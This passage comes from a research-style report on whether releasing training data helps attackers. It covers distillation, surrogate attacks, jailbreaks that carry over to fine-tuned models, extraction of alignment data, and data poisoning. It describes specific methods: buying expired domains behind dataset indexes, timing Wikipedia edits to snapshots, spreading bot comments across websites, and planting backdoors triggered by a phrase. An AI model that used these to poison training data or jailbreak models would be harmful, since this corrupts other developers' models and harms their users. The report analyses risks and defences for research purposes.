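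The student also tends not to overtake its teacher. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews work suggesting that the teacher's performance is an upper limit, that weak students fail to learn from very complex traces, and that students pick up their teacher's particular flaws. Olmo 3 came close to such a limit. After the first stage of post-training, further imitation of traces from Qwen3 32B, a comparable model, made it worse. Ettinger and colleagues then paired those traces with much poorer ones from a tiny model and trained Olmo 3 on the pairs as preference data, and its 2025 AIME score rose from 66.2 to 70.7 percent. Answers that no longer help as examples to imitate can therefore still be useful as preference data.

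How much the teacher's strength matters isn't settled. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trains models to reason about images as well as text, found that two stronger teachers each improved the average score by at least 4.5 points. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on the same tests.

Training on traces also takes a lot of computing because they are long. In *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025), one teacher model answered the same questions with its reasoning switched on and off. The answers with reasoning were 5 to 20 times longer. For a fixed amount of computing, training on them was among the best choices only for open-ended tasks and for students of at least 7 billion weights. In other cases, training a larger model on answers without reasoning worked better.

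Test scores probably overstate what the student has gained. Guha and colleagues tested distilled models on several versions of a simple puzzle, which had different details but the same solution. Their 32-billion-weight model solved two versions almost every time and a third almost never. Models that had also gone through reinforcement learning showed similar variation, so distillation may not be the cause.

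Student models don't reliably acquire their teacher's caution along with its abilities. As the OpenThoughts datasets improved, the models trained on them gave answers with the most harmful grade to a growing share of harmful requests, up from 36.8 to 55.5 percent. The last dataset contained no safety examples. Someone who wanted a model without safeguards could easily have removed them anyway, but in this case that step wasn't needed.

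#### Whether the teacher is open or closed

These experiments don't show that publishing the OpenThoughts traces created much new risk. The release saved people money and months of experiments, but anyone could already download QwQ-32B to get its abilities, or generate its traces for about $60,000.

It would be different if a company published traces from a strong model whose weights it kept private. Outsiders can otherwise collect such traces only by sending the model many questions, which costs money and which the company can notice and stop. The company can also hide or change the reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) studies how to rewrite traces so that readers can still follow them but student models learn less from them. A company that published its complete post-training data would give up all of these defences. Nobody has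 measured how capable a student model could become with such data from one of the strongest closed models. The best available experiments used older and mostly open teacher models, so they may understate the effect.

### Are weights worth much more than data?

Tom Costello of the AI company Ceramic.ai argues in *Datasets are Where Its At* (2025) that weights are "not really that much more valuable than the raw datasets", because there is a well-known way of turning datasets into weights. His example is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which he considered close to the best reasoning models of its time. Its architecture dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, and its training used no new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). He concludes that the model's quality came entirely from its data, and says Alibaba had been open about where it got that data. He adds that the main sources are well known, the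 usual filters are simple, and machine-written data works mainly in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

He names three inventions that would be worth stealing from a lab: a new architecture, a way to generate better data for tasks where correctness is hard to check, and an optimiser that beats the standard one. Ceramic.ai was working on all three, so he had a commercial reason to present them as the missing pieces.

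Costello was playing down the danger of leaked weights, and didn't warn against publishing data. But if he is right that data and weights are nearly equal in value, publishing data can't be much safer than releasing weights. How far that holds depends on the recipient. Costello had in mind a geopolitical rival. A government or large company can afford the $4 million to train a model like Olmo 3, and perhaps the hundreds of millions for a much larger one, so data and a good recipe may well be most of what it needs. A criminal group can't pay for training on that scale, but it can run a downloaded model the same day. Even a rival state would save months by starting from finished weights.

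Later evidence also weakens his claim that the data is easy to reproduce. He dismissed the idea of paying people to write training text because 100,000 people writing a million tokens each would produce only 100 billion tokens, which "barely moves the needle". Olmo 3's training stage on selected data used exactly that many tokens and raised its mathematics score by about 18 points. This shows that a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal, and a rival can't get such data just by knowing the usual sources. It doesn't show that hiring writers would be worthwhile, because some of the text in that stage was machine-written.

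### A plan for openness that keeps data closed

AI 2040, a set of policy proposals from July 2026, calls for much more openness but would still withhold some training data. Its central plan is a deal between the United States and China to slow down AI development, in which each side can verify what the other is doing. Under the preferred version, the public could see nearly all research at the leading AI projects almost immediately, including algorithms, code and experiments. But the weights, significant fractions of the training data and some of the training settings would stay inside guarded data centres, where no one, inside or outside the companies, could view them directly.

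The writers would guard the weights because a leak would greatly speed up secret projects by parties evading the deal, and would increase misuse. They accept that the published algorithms would also help secret projects, but they worry more about bad regulation, and they think public scrutiny would make regulation better.

They give no separate reason for guarding the data, but their estimate of leaks suggests one. They estimate, very roughly, that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would reach outsiders under this scheme. The figure depends on how much progress comes from visible changes, such as new architectures, and how much from better datasets. They count better datasets as part of algorithmic progress, so withholding the data would keep some of that progress from a secret project.

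That makes sense in the world the plan describes. If every algorithm is public and a government has hidden processors, good data is one of the few things it still lacks. The same dataset would be less useful today to an outsider who has neither the code nor the processors. The plan is also meant for systems that may match or exceed the best human experts, and it doesn't claim that corpora like Olmo 3's are dangerous now.

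One of the plan's safeguards against theft is to make everything leaving the research data centres share a connection of about one megabyte a second. This would protect large files much better than small ones. A corpus of 6 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, would take about nine months to get out. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model would take 18 hours, and those of a far larger model several weeks. A thousand reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each would take 40 seconds.

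## Does knowing the training data help someone attack the finished model?

Attacking a model means getting it to make a particular mistake. An attacker can use a rough imitation of the model, rather than an exact copy, to find where the original is likely to fail. Training data could help people build such an imitation even if they could never afford to rebuild the model.

Security researchers studied this possibility long before chatbots, in a field called adversarial machine learning. They mostly attacked classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate email.

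### What an attacker can know

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, describe an attacker's knowledge with four items:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, and X is the set of features (the properties of an input that the system measures, such as the words in an email). The learning algorithm is f, and the weights are w. A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only a stand-in. For example, D̂ is data from a similar source, and ŵ is the weights the attacker gets by training on it.

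A language model's features are hardly secret, because its input is ordinary text. If the developer publishes no training code, the four possible releases leave an attacker with the following:

| What the developer publishes | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Neither data nor weights | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) |
| Data only | (D, X, f̂, ŵ) |
| Weights only | (D̂, X, f, w) |
| Data and weights | (D, X, f, w) |

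Even in the first row, the attacker knows something about the data. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone who knows a system's purpose can guess what its developer trained it on. A network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals, and a chatbot must have learned largely from web text. Publishing the data therefore helps the attacker only to the extent that this guess was wrong.

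NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a "white-box" attacker as one who knows everything about a system, including its training data. An attacker who has the weights but not the data is "gray-box". But the white-box attacks on classifiers that NIST describes use only the model's architecture and weights. They follow a gradient, which can be calculated for a given input without the training data. The data therefore seems to matter mainly to attackers who don't have the weights.

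### Surrogate models

An attacker who has the training data but not the weights can train a surrogate model to stand in for the target. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes a case in which the target's developer used public data but kept the algorithm private, so the attacker trains a different kind of model on the same data. The attacker then looks for inputs that fool the surrogate and sends only those to the target. The attack transfers if those inputs fool the target too.

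A simple spam filter shows why this can work. Suppose it adds up a weight for each word in a message and blocks the message if the total is above zero. The weights below are invented.

| Word | Target's weight | Surrogate's weight |
|---|---|---|
| prize | +3.0 | +3.4 |
| meeting | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| invoice | −2.0 | −1.7 |

A message containing only "prize" scores +3.4 on the surrogate. Adding "meeting" and "invoice" lowers the score to −0.2, so the attacker expects the message to get through. The same message scores −0.5 on the real filter and gets through. None of the surrogate's weights exactly matched the real filter's, but they were close enough for the attack to transfer.

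Different large neural networks trained for the same task tend to draw the boundaries between categories in similar places. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) considers attackers who can collect only data similar to the target model's training data, and who use it to train a surrogate model. According to NIST, the paper found that whether an attack built on the surrogate also works on the target depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

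Having the original data should still help. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) explains that the data an attacker collects may have gaps that the target's training data doesn't. An attack that exploits such a gap will work on the attacker's surrogate model but fail on the target, so the attacker will be overconfident.

### An experiment on a malware detector

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) measured how much the original training data helps an attacker. The experiment targeted PDFrate, an online service that scores how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. Its creators had described 135 of its 202 features, and researchers could download one of its training sets, which contained 10,000 files.

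The attackers took 100 malicious PDFs, nearly all of which PDFrate had scored at 100 percent. They disguised the files by inserting content that PDF readers ignore, which let them change about a third of the features while the files stayed malicious. In some trials they prepared the disguises using PDFrate's original training files, and in others they used a collection of the same size from a virus-scanning site and web searches. They prepared the files entirely on their own machines and submitted only the finished versions.

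The table shows the median score PDFrate gave the disguised files. Lower scores are better for the attacker.

| Attack | Prepared with similar files | Prepared with the original training files |
|---|---|---|
| Following the gradient of a surrogate of a different type from PDFrate's classifier | 34% | 29% |
| Imitating harmless files, checked on a surrogate of the same type | 37% | 28% |

Attacks without the original training data lowered the scores by more than 60 points, and using that data lowered them by a further 5 to 9. An attack could work with an inaccurate surrogate. The one behind the 34 percent result classified only 61 percent of PDFrate's original training files correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

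The data made more difference to how well the attackers could predict their results. With the original files, their own copy of the classifier predicted a median score of 29 percent, and PDFrate gave 28 percent. With similar files, their copy predicted 18 percent but PDFrate gave 37 percent, the kind of overconfidence that *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describes. Accurate predictions are useful to an attacker who might be caught after a failed attempt.

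Šrndić and Laskov ranked training data as the second most useful thing for an attacker to know, after the features. They didn't test an attacker who had PDFrate's actual trained model, so their results can't show how data compares with weights.

### Looking for gaps in safety training

Attackers of large language models have less reason to build a surrogate model from the target's own data. Training a full copy can cost millions of dollars, while other developers' open-weight models are free to download. Researchers used open models to develop strings of characters that also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, and they did not need those models' training data.

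An attacker could still read a published dataset to find out what the safety training missed. Zingg and colleagues argue this about languages. Several studies found that jailbreaks succeed more often in languages that are rare in a model's training data, probably because the model has learned enough of the language to answer a request but not enough to recognise when one is harmful. Other research supports this explanation, finding that models are worse at telling harmful from harmless requests outside English, although they seem to use much the same internal mechanism to refuse in every language.

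If the data is public, an attacker can count how much text is in each language, both in the pretraining data and among the safety examples, and try attacks in the languages with the least coverage. Zingg and colleagues say that this "could make it easier" to choose a language. They infer this from the jailbreak studies, which measured how well attacks work in different languages. None of the evidence they cite compares attackers who had seen the dataset with attackers who hadn't.

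The benefit to an attacker may be small, because the languages that are rare on the web are already well known. An attacker can also translate a request into 50 languages and see which one works. The language counts would be most useful against a closed model whose developer watches for repeated attempts. The developer can also use the counts to find the gaps. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that adding safety examples in more languages reduces the problem.

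Published refusal examples could similarly help an attacker, who could read them to see which dangerous topics and phrasings the developer had thought of, then try something different. In *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) claim more generally that malicious people can study a model's training data to develop better attacks, but they don't measure how much it helps. The closest evidence that Zingg and colleagues cite concerns guardrails, the protective measures around a model. Some studies suggest that attackers with access to guardrails succeed more often. However, those attackers can test their attacks against the guardrails, which they couldn't do with a list of examples.

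Refusal examples are also an unreliable guide to what a model will refuse, because models generalise from them and later training can change the result. For instance, the smaller Apertus model began refusing most harmless but suspicious-looking requests only after the stage that included its safety examples, which someone who had read only those examples would not have predicted.

### Attacking with weights but no fine-tuning data

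Companies often build a product by fine-tuning an open-weight model on private data. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies whether someone could jailbreak such a product by working only on the open model. The attacker knows which model the company started from and has its weights, but knows nothing about the fine-tuning data or settings and can't send the product test questions.

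The researchers used eight open chat models with roughly 7 to 13 billion weights. The paper calls these "pretrained", but they had already been through safety training. The researchers fine-tuned five versions of each model: two on general instructions, two on programming and one on school mathematics. To attack one version, they used the open model and the other four versions to learn which jailbreaks tend to survive fine-tuning. They then prepared jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests and tried them on the version they were attacking. A jailbreak counted as a success only if it worked on both the open model and the fine-tuned version.

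Average success rates ranged from 62.6 to 89.0 percent, depending on the starting model. Methods that didn't use the starting model's weights stayed below 26 percent. One of these translated requests into other languages and succeeded 11 to 25 percent of the time. Knowing how well the training data covered each language might have improved that rate, but Tan and colleagues didn't test this.

The fine-tuned model's exact weights helped attackers more than the starting model's weights did. One older gradient-based method was about 1.8 to 3.1 times as successful with the exact weights.

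The results suggest that the fine-tuning data would have helped the attackers little. The mathematics version was the only one of the five that wasn't closely related to any of the others, so the attackers had no similar data to learn from. On the smaller Llama 2 model, their attack still worked on 69 percent of requests to the mathematics version, compared with 66 to 78 percent for the others.

Tan and colleagues also added harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data, which the attacker never saw. Across the four starting models they tested, the attack's success rate fell from 67–89 percent to 52–75 percent. Some of that drop probably came from the extra safety training and would have happened even if the attacker had read the examples.

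Hiding the weights seemed to work better. In a defence the team designed, the company secretly rearranges and rescales the open model's weights before fine-tuning it. The attack's success rate fell to between 18 and 31 percent. This is surprising, because the rearranged model behaves exactly like the original until fine-tuning begins. Other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the defence.

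The attack often worked even when the team prepared it on a different model from the one they targeted. Many combinations of unrelated models gave success rates above 60 percent, although jailbreaks prepared on the larger Llama 2 model averaged only about 37 percent. Anyone attacking a closed model can already download unrelated open models, so published training data would help them only if it made better attacks possible than those models already do.

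*One Leak Away* therefore shows that attackers can do well with weights and no knowledge of the fine-tuning data. It doesn't show what they could do with data alone, because every version of the main attack used some model's weights. The tested models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

### Recovering data that a developer withheld

Withholding data protects a model only if attackers can't get the same information another way. Researchers have recovered memorised passages even from closed models, and Zingg and colleagues call it naive to assume that unpublished training data will stay hidden. Someone who wants to know what the safety training covered can learn as much from the gist of an example as from its exact words.

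Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tried to recover post-training data by this looser standard. They chose Olmo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, as one target because its published data let them check the results. They gave the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message, so it had to make up both the request and the answer. They collected a million of these texts and searched the 939,000 examples from Olmo 2's instruction training for the closest match to each.

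They measured closeness with a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which reflects its meaning. The similarity of texts a and b is the sum of the products of their numbers:

s(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ

A text compared with itself has an embedding similarity score of 1, and Barbero and colleagues counted 0.95 or more as a match. In one case, the model produced a real mathematics question from its training data with the same answer but different wrong options. The embeddings gave this pair 0.986, while comparing characters gave 0.699, well short of the 0.9 that such comparisons usually require. The team estimates that comparing characters would have missed at least nine-tenths of the data they could extract. They also trained a base model on extracted data and recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

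The researchers chose the threshold by hand, and some matches may reflect a common format rather than memorization of a particular example. The method also requires control over the formatting around a message, which closed services don't normally allow, so it doesn't immediately work on them.

Extraction is also better at showing what a dataset contains than what it lacks. If a million generated texts include no Welsh, the training data may still contain some, but someone with the published files could check. Withholding post-training data therefore hides its gaps more than its contents. Hiding the gaps matters little if the weights are public, because attackers can test the model privately as often as they like. It matters more for a closed model, where every test passes through the developer's servers.

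### An experiment that would settle the question

Zingg and colleagues call for research that measures how much each part of a release, and each combination of parts, adds to the security risk. For data and weights, this would take four groups of attackers, one for each row of the first table in this section. Every group would attack the same model with the same money, computing power and time, and would have an ordinary user's access to the model. One group would get nothing else, one would also get the training data, one would also get the weights, and one would also get both.

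If S is the share of harmful requests for which a group finds a working jailbreak, the value of the data to an attacker is:

- with private weights: S(data) − S(neither)
- with public weights: S(both) − S(weights)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the groups succeeded on 30 percent of requests with neither the data nor the weights, 36 percent with only the data, 70 percent with only the weights, and 71 percent with both. Publishing the data would then raise the success rate by 6 percentage points for a closed model and 1 point for an open-weight model. Publishing the weights would raise it by 40 points if the data were private and 35 points if the data were already public.

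The test would need nearly 1,000 requests per group to detect a difference between 30 and 36 percent by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size). With 100 requests per group, the number used in *One Leak Away*, such a difference could easily be due to chance.

The experimenters should also vary how many attempts each group may make. In the PDFrate experiment, the original data mostly helped attackers predict what would work, and that advantage could disappear if they had unlimited attempts. The experimenters should test pretraining and post-training data separately, because a developer can publish one without the other.

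The target has to be a model whose weights nobody outside the developer has seen. A developer of fully open models could run the experiment shortly before releasing a model's weights.

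## Does publishing a dataset make later models easier to poison?

Data poisoning means planting material that will end up in a model's training data. Developers usually publish a dataset after they have finished training their own model on it, when newly planted material can no longer affect that model. The risk is to developers who later train on the same data or the same sources, and to the people who use their models.

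Weights are of little use to this kind of attacker because they reveal almost nothing about which web pages another developer will download next year. Someone can tamper with a published model and pass the copy off as the original, but Zingg and colleagues point out that users can detect this by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original's. Published data could therefore pose a greater poisoning risk to later models than published weights, though weights are usually considered the greater risk overall.

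The risk depends heavily on the form of the release. If a dataset is published as an index of links, an attacker has time to change the linked pages and images before people download them. Later changes to the web don't affect a full copy of the data.

### Buying the addresses in an index

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could exploit an index of web addresses. They call the attack split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the index and the person who trains on it see different content at the same address.

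The simplest way to change that content is to buy an expired domain name. When an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can register it and serve whatever they like at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on will fetch the new material, so the attacker doesn't need to know when a download will happen.

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets that list the addresses of images, each with a caption or a person's name. In August 2022, someone with $1,000 could have bought enough expired domains to control between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of the images, depending on the dataset. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because compiling it had taken nearly a year. By then, 0.1 percent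 of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000.

Controlling such small shares can be enough to poison a model. The team replaced images in its own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images with captions. A domain owner can't change the captions, which are stored in the index, so the team picked addresses whose captions already contained the label it wanted. When the team replaced 1,000 images per target picture (0.00025 percent of the dataset), the model gave the target the wrong label in 60 percent of cases. The same method made a filter for sexual images flag a harmless picture in about 90 percent of cases.

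People were also still downloading these datasets. The researchers bought six expired domains from each one, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the visits. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The attack was therefore cheap and practical, but when they searched two of the datasets, they found no evidence that anyone had used it. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

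Publishing the index clearly adds to the risk here, because without it an attacker would have to guess which of the web's many lapsed domains a developer's software would visit.

### Hashes and full copies

The publisher can stop split-view poisoning by releasing slightly more information. A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The publisher records the hash h of each image when compiling the index. Someone who later downloads an image x′ from the listed address calculates its hash, H(x′), and keeps the image only if

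H(x′) = h

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes of their images. The team also added an option to the most popular download tool that checks images against these hashes. But users have to turn this option on, and three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Strict hash checking also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so strict checking would discard more than 60 percent of the surviving images. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

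A full copy avoids that loss because everyone who downloads it gets the files as the publisher saved them, even if the original sites have changed. Hashes show whether anyone has altered the copy since. A developer who replaces a bare index with a full copy and hashes therefore discloses more while making the data harder to poison. A bare index is more exposed than either a general data summary or a full copy, so the risk doesn't rise steadily with disclosure.

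Carlini and colleagues agree that full copies would be the simplest defence, but consider them unrealistic for large image collections because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Full copies are more feasible for text, as the release of Olmo 3's corpus shows. The team also recommends publishing the addresses, captions and hashes together in a form that everyone can compare, so that a dishonest or hacked publisher can't secretly give people different versions.

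Governments have taken up some of this advice. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced guidance it had written with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*). According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the guidance describes split-view poisoning, repeats the $60 figure and recommends cryptographic hashes.

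### Snapshots on a timetable

Hashes and full copies can't remove poison that was already in the data when the publisher copied it. Wikipedia, for example, asks developers not to crawl its live pages and instead offers complete snapshots, which many of them use for training. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but if the snapshot software copies an article before they do, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

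Carlini and colleagues found that attackers could predict when a Wikipedia snapshot would copy an article and edit it just beforehand, an attack they call frontrunning. When they studied it, English Wikipedia started its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace over nearly a day, so an article copied 14 hours into one snapshot would be copied about 14 hours into the next. Most of the researchers' predictions fell within about half an hour of their best estimate of the true copying time.

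The researchers compared these predictions with how long volunteers had taken to undo past edits, and made no edits themselves. By their cautious estimate, 6.5 percent of malicious edits would get into a snapshot. Across 35 other languages, the share ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, and most of these Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. An attacker who tried this on a large scale would probably hit editing limits or have their accounts blocked.

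Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, which would protect about 90 percent of them if the copying took 24 hours. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

Publishing a training corpus adds almost nothing to this risk. Attackers already know that developers use Wikipedia, and the snapshot timetable is public. If a developer reveals which snapshot it used, attackers learn about one they can no longer change.

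### How many documents are enough?

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison an attacker needs as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish when its prompt contains a trigger phrase. The backdoor survived post-training if poisoned text made up at least 0.001 percent of the pretraining data. In a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, about the size of Olmo 3's, that would be 60 million tokens. If an attacker needs a fixed share, poisoning gets harder as datasets grow.

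Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, at least for the backdoor they tested. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens.

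The backdoor worked in models of every size tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included only 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and the actual rises were above 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the training text.

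Souly and colleagues found a similar result for fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a trigger phrase. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

If these results hold for larger models, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because attackers have more places to plant the same few hundred documents. Carlini and colleagues' estimate for English Wikipedia implies that getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 well-timed edits. Moderators would probably notice that many, but an attacker could spread the poisoned text over thousands of other sites.

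There are several reasons not to treat 250 as a general threshold:

- Gibberish is a nuisance more than a danger. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the experiments as covering "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".
- Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually weakened when training continued on clean text.
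- Their largest training set had 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's has about 23 times as many. Current developers also train on far more tokens per weight.

Two later papers add to these doubts. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training and depends on the model's size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) put 250 poisoned documents into the training data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. After post-training, the trigger did not work in any of them. In a related test, poison that made up 0.01 percent of the data worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts by the end of post-training. These were single runs on small models, but the backdoor was closer to what an attacker would want than gibberish output is.

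A few hundred documents can therefore plant a crude backdoor in a model that has only been pretrained, but nobody has shown that they can plant a dangerous one in a model that has also been trained as an assistant.

### Planting text without knowing the dataset

If an attacker needs only a few hundred documents, posting text across the web may work without any knowledge of the target's dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has no access to a developer's data, code or weights, and who uses software to post comments on many websites in the hope that the developer will collect them.

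To avoid harming real sites, the researchers simulated the attack on about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in many training datasets. They replaced existing comments with planted ones, ran the pages through the published tools the Olmo team had used to prepare its web text, and measured how much was left after each step.

| Step | Share that passes |
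|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |

The last figure combines three kinds of filter. Rules about length, repetition and unusual symbols let through 28.8 percent of pages. Of those, 40.4 percent passed a test for English, and 47.1 percent of the remainder passed a test of quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product of the three steps:

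0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

To get 250 comments into the data, an attacker would need about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts.

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would have to post only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). But in a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without an account. To find 6,300 open pages, an attacker would have to search more than 800,000 pages. Software can do that search, but spam filters and moderators would remove some of the comments, and the simulation could not measure how many.

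It is also doubtful that 250 comments would be enough, because that number comes from Souly and colleagues' experiments, where the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, and nobody has shown that the number applies to comments that short.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, which removes certain kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues tested this with a small OpenAI model. Random characters survived in 1.2 percent of documents, and a trigger phrase combined with a harmful answer survived in 6.7 percent. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent. Propaganda is much more likely to survive rewriting than a backdoor is.

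#### Effects on trained models

Graf and colleagues next tested whether such claims influence a model. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into the pretraining data of five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They measured how often each model preferred answers that favoured the promoted company. The table shows the increase in this rate, in percentage points, over a model of the same size trained on clean data.

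| Model size (weights) | After pretraining, 0.001% poison | After pretraining, 0.1% poison | After instruction tuning, 0.001% poison | After instruction tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

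The poison clearly affected every model during pretraining. At the lowest dose, the larger models were more susceptible than the smaller ones. Training on clean instruction examples then removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the largest kept less than 15 percent.

These comments were also easy to spot because they imitated a chat transcript with labels for the user and the assistant. When the researchers removed the labels, so that the text looked more like an ordinary comment, the effect on the largest model disappeared after instruction tuning.

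Even the lowest dose, 0.001 percent, was much larger than 250 comments. The 1.3-billion-weight model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose was roughly 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of average length. At a success rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would need nearly 8 million attempts to shift this small model's preferences by two or three points.

The attack is therefore feasible, but it looks weak against a finished assistant. If models hundreds of times larger behave the same way, instruction tuning may remove nearly all of the effect, though nobody has tested this.

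### Does knowing the dataset or its filters help?

Withholding a dataset can't prevent the kind of poisoning Graf and colleagues describe, because their attacker never sees the target's dataset. But publishing it could make the attack more efficient. Graf and colleagues note that developers of open-data models reveal their exact sources and share their filtering tools, and that attackers could use both to improve their methods. They write that the size of this improvement "remains to be analyzed".

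Zingg and colleagues are more confident, concluding from earlier research that an attacker who knows how a developer filters data can get past the filter. They consider this especially concerning because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still works after a developer releases the weights. But one of the three studies they cite, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, did not test whether attackers can get past a known filter. It says only that it "seems plausible" that a dedicated attacker could get around a fixed list of filters, and calls for experiments.

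In a small experiment, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write comments containing false claims, put them through the published filters and revise them using the results. After several rounds, the comments were not significantly more likely to pass the filters.

This is probably because the filters evaluate a whole page, and a comment is only a small part of it, so rewording the comment has little effect on whether the page passes. Pages passed at similar rates with their original comments (7.2 percent) and with planted ones (5.5 percent).

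Filters can be much more effective when the poison makes up the whole document. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested a different attack, which used specially constructed text, and a quality filter published by NVIDIA rejected all of it. However, the researchers had not tried to disguise the text, so the test shows only how the filter performs against a careless attacker. An attacker who could run the same filter beforehand would at least know that the text needed more work.

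Knowing the filters may help an attacker more in choosing which pages to comment on than in choosing what to write. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, about 94 percent of the comments that survived conversion to plain text were lost because the page failed a filter. An attacker who could predict perfectly which pages would pass would need only about 350 comments (250 / 0.719) instead of 6,300. A published corpus could help an attacker make these predictions even if the filters were secret, because it shows which sites passed last time. Nobody has measured the benefit, and it would be smaller in practice because pages change and developers revise their filters. An attacker can also use other developers' published corpora and filters to make similar predictions about a closed model.

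Models trained on languages with little text online may be easier to poison. An attacker could control a larger share of the available pages in such a language, and published data would show how little text there is. Graf and colleagues warn that this makes poisoning a particular concern for groups that train models in languages other than English.

Some defences don't depend on secrecy. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before filtering a page, or apply stricter rules to pages where anyone can post. They could also compare each page with an earlier snapshot and treat new comments with suspicion. Removing all comments prevents even an attacker who knows about the defence from using them, but the developer also loses any useful text in them.

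### Poison in datasets that others reuse

Publishing a poisoned dataset also exposes every developer who trains on it, whereas poison in a private dataset affects only its owner's models. Developers do reuse each other's data, as the Olmo team did with questions and reasoning traces from OpenThoughts. An attacker can also create a poisoned dataset and publish it for others to use. Poisoned training examples affect the model, unlike the malicious code in some datasets, which attacks the computer.

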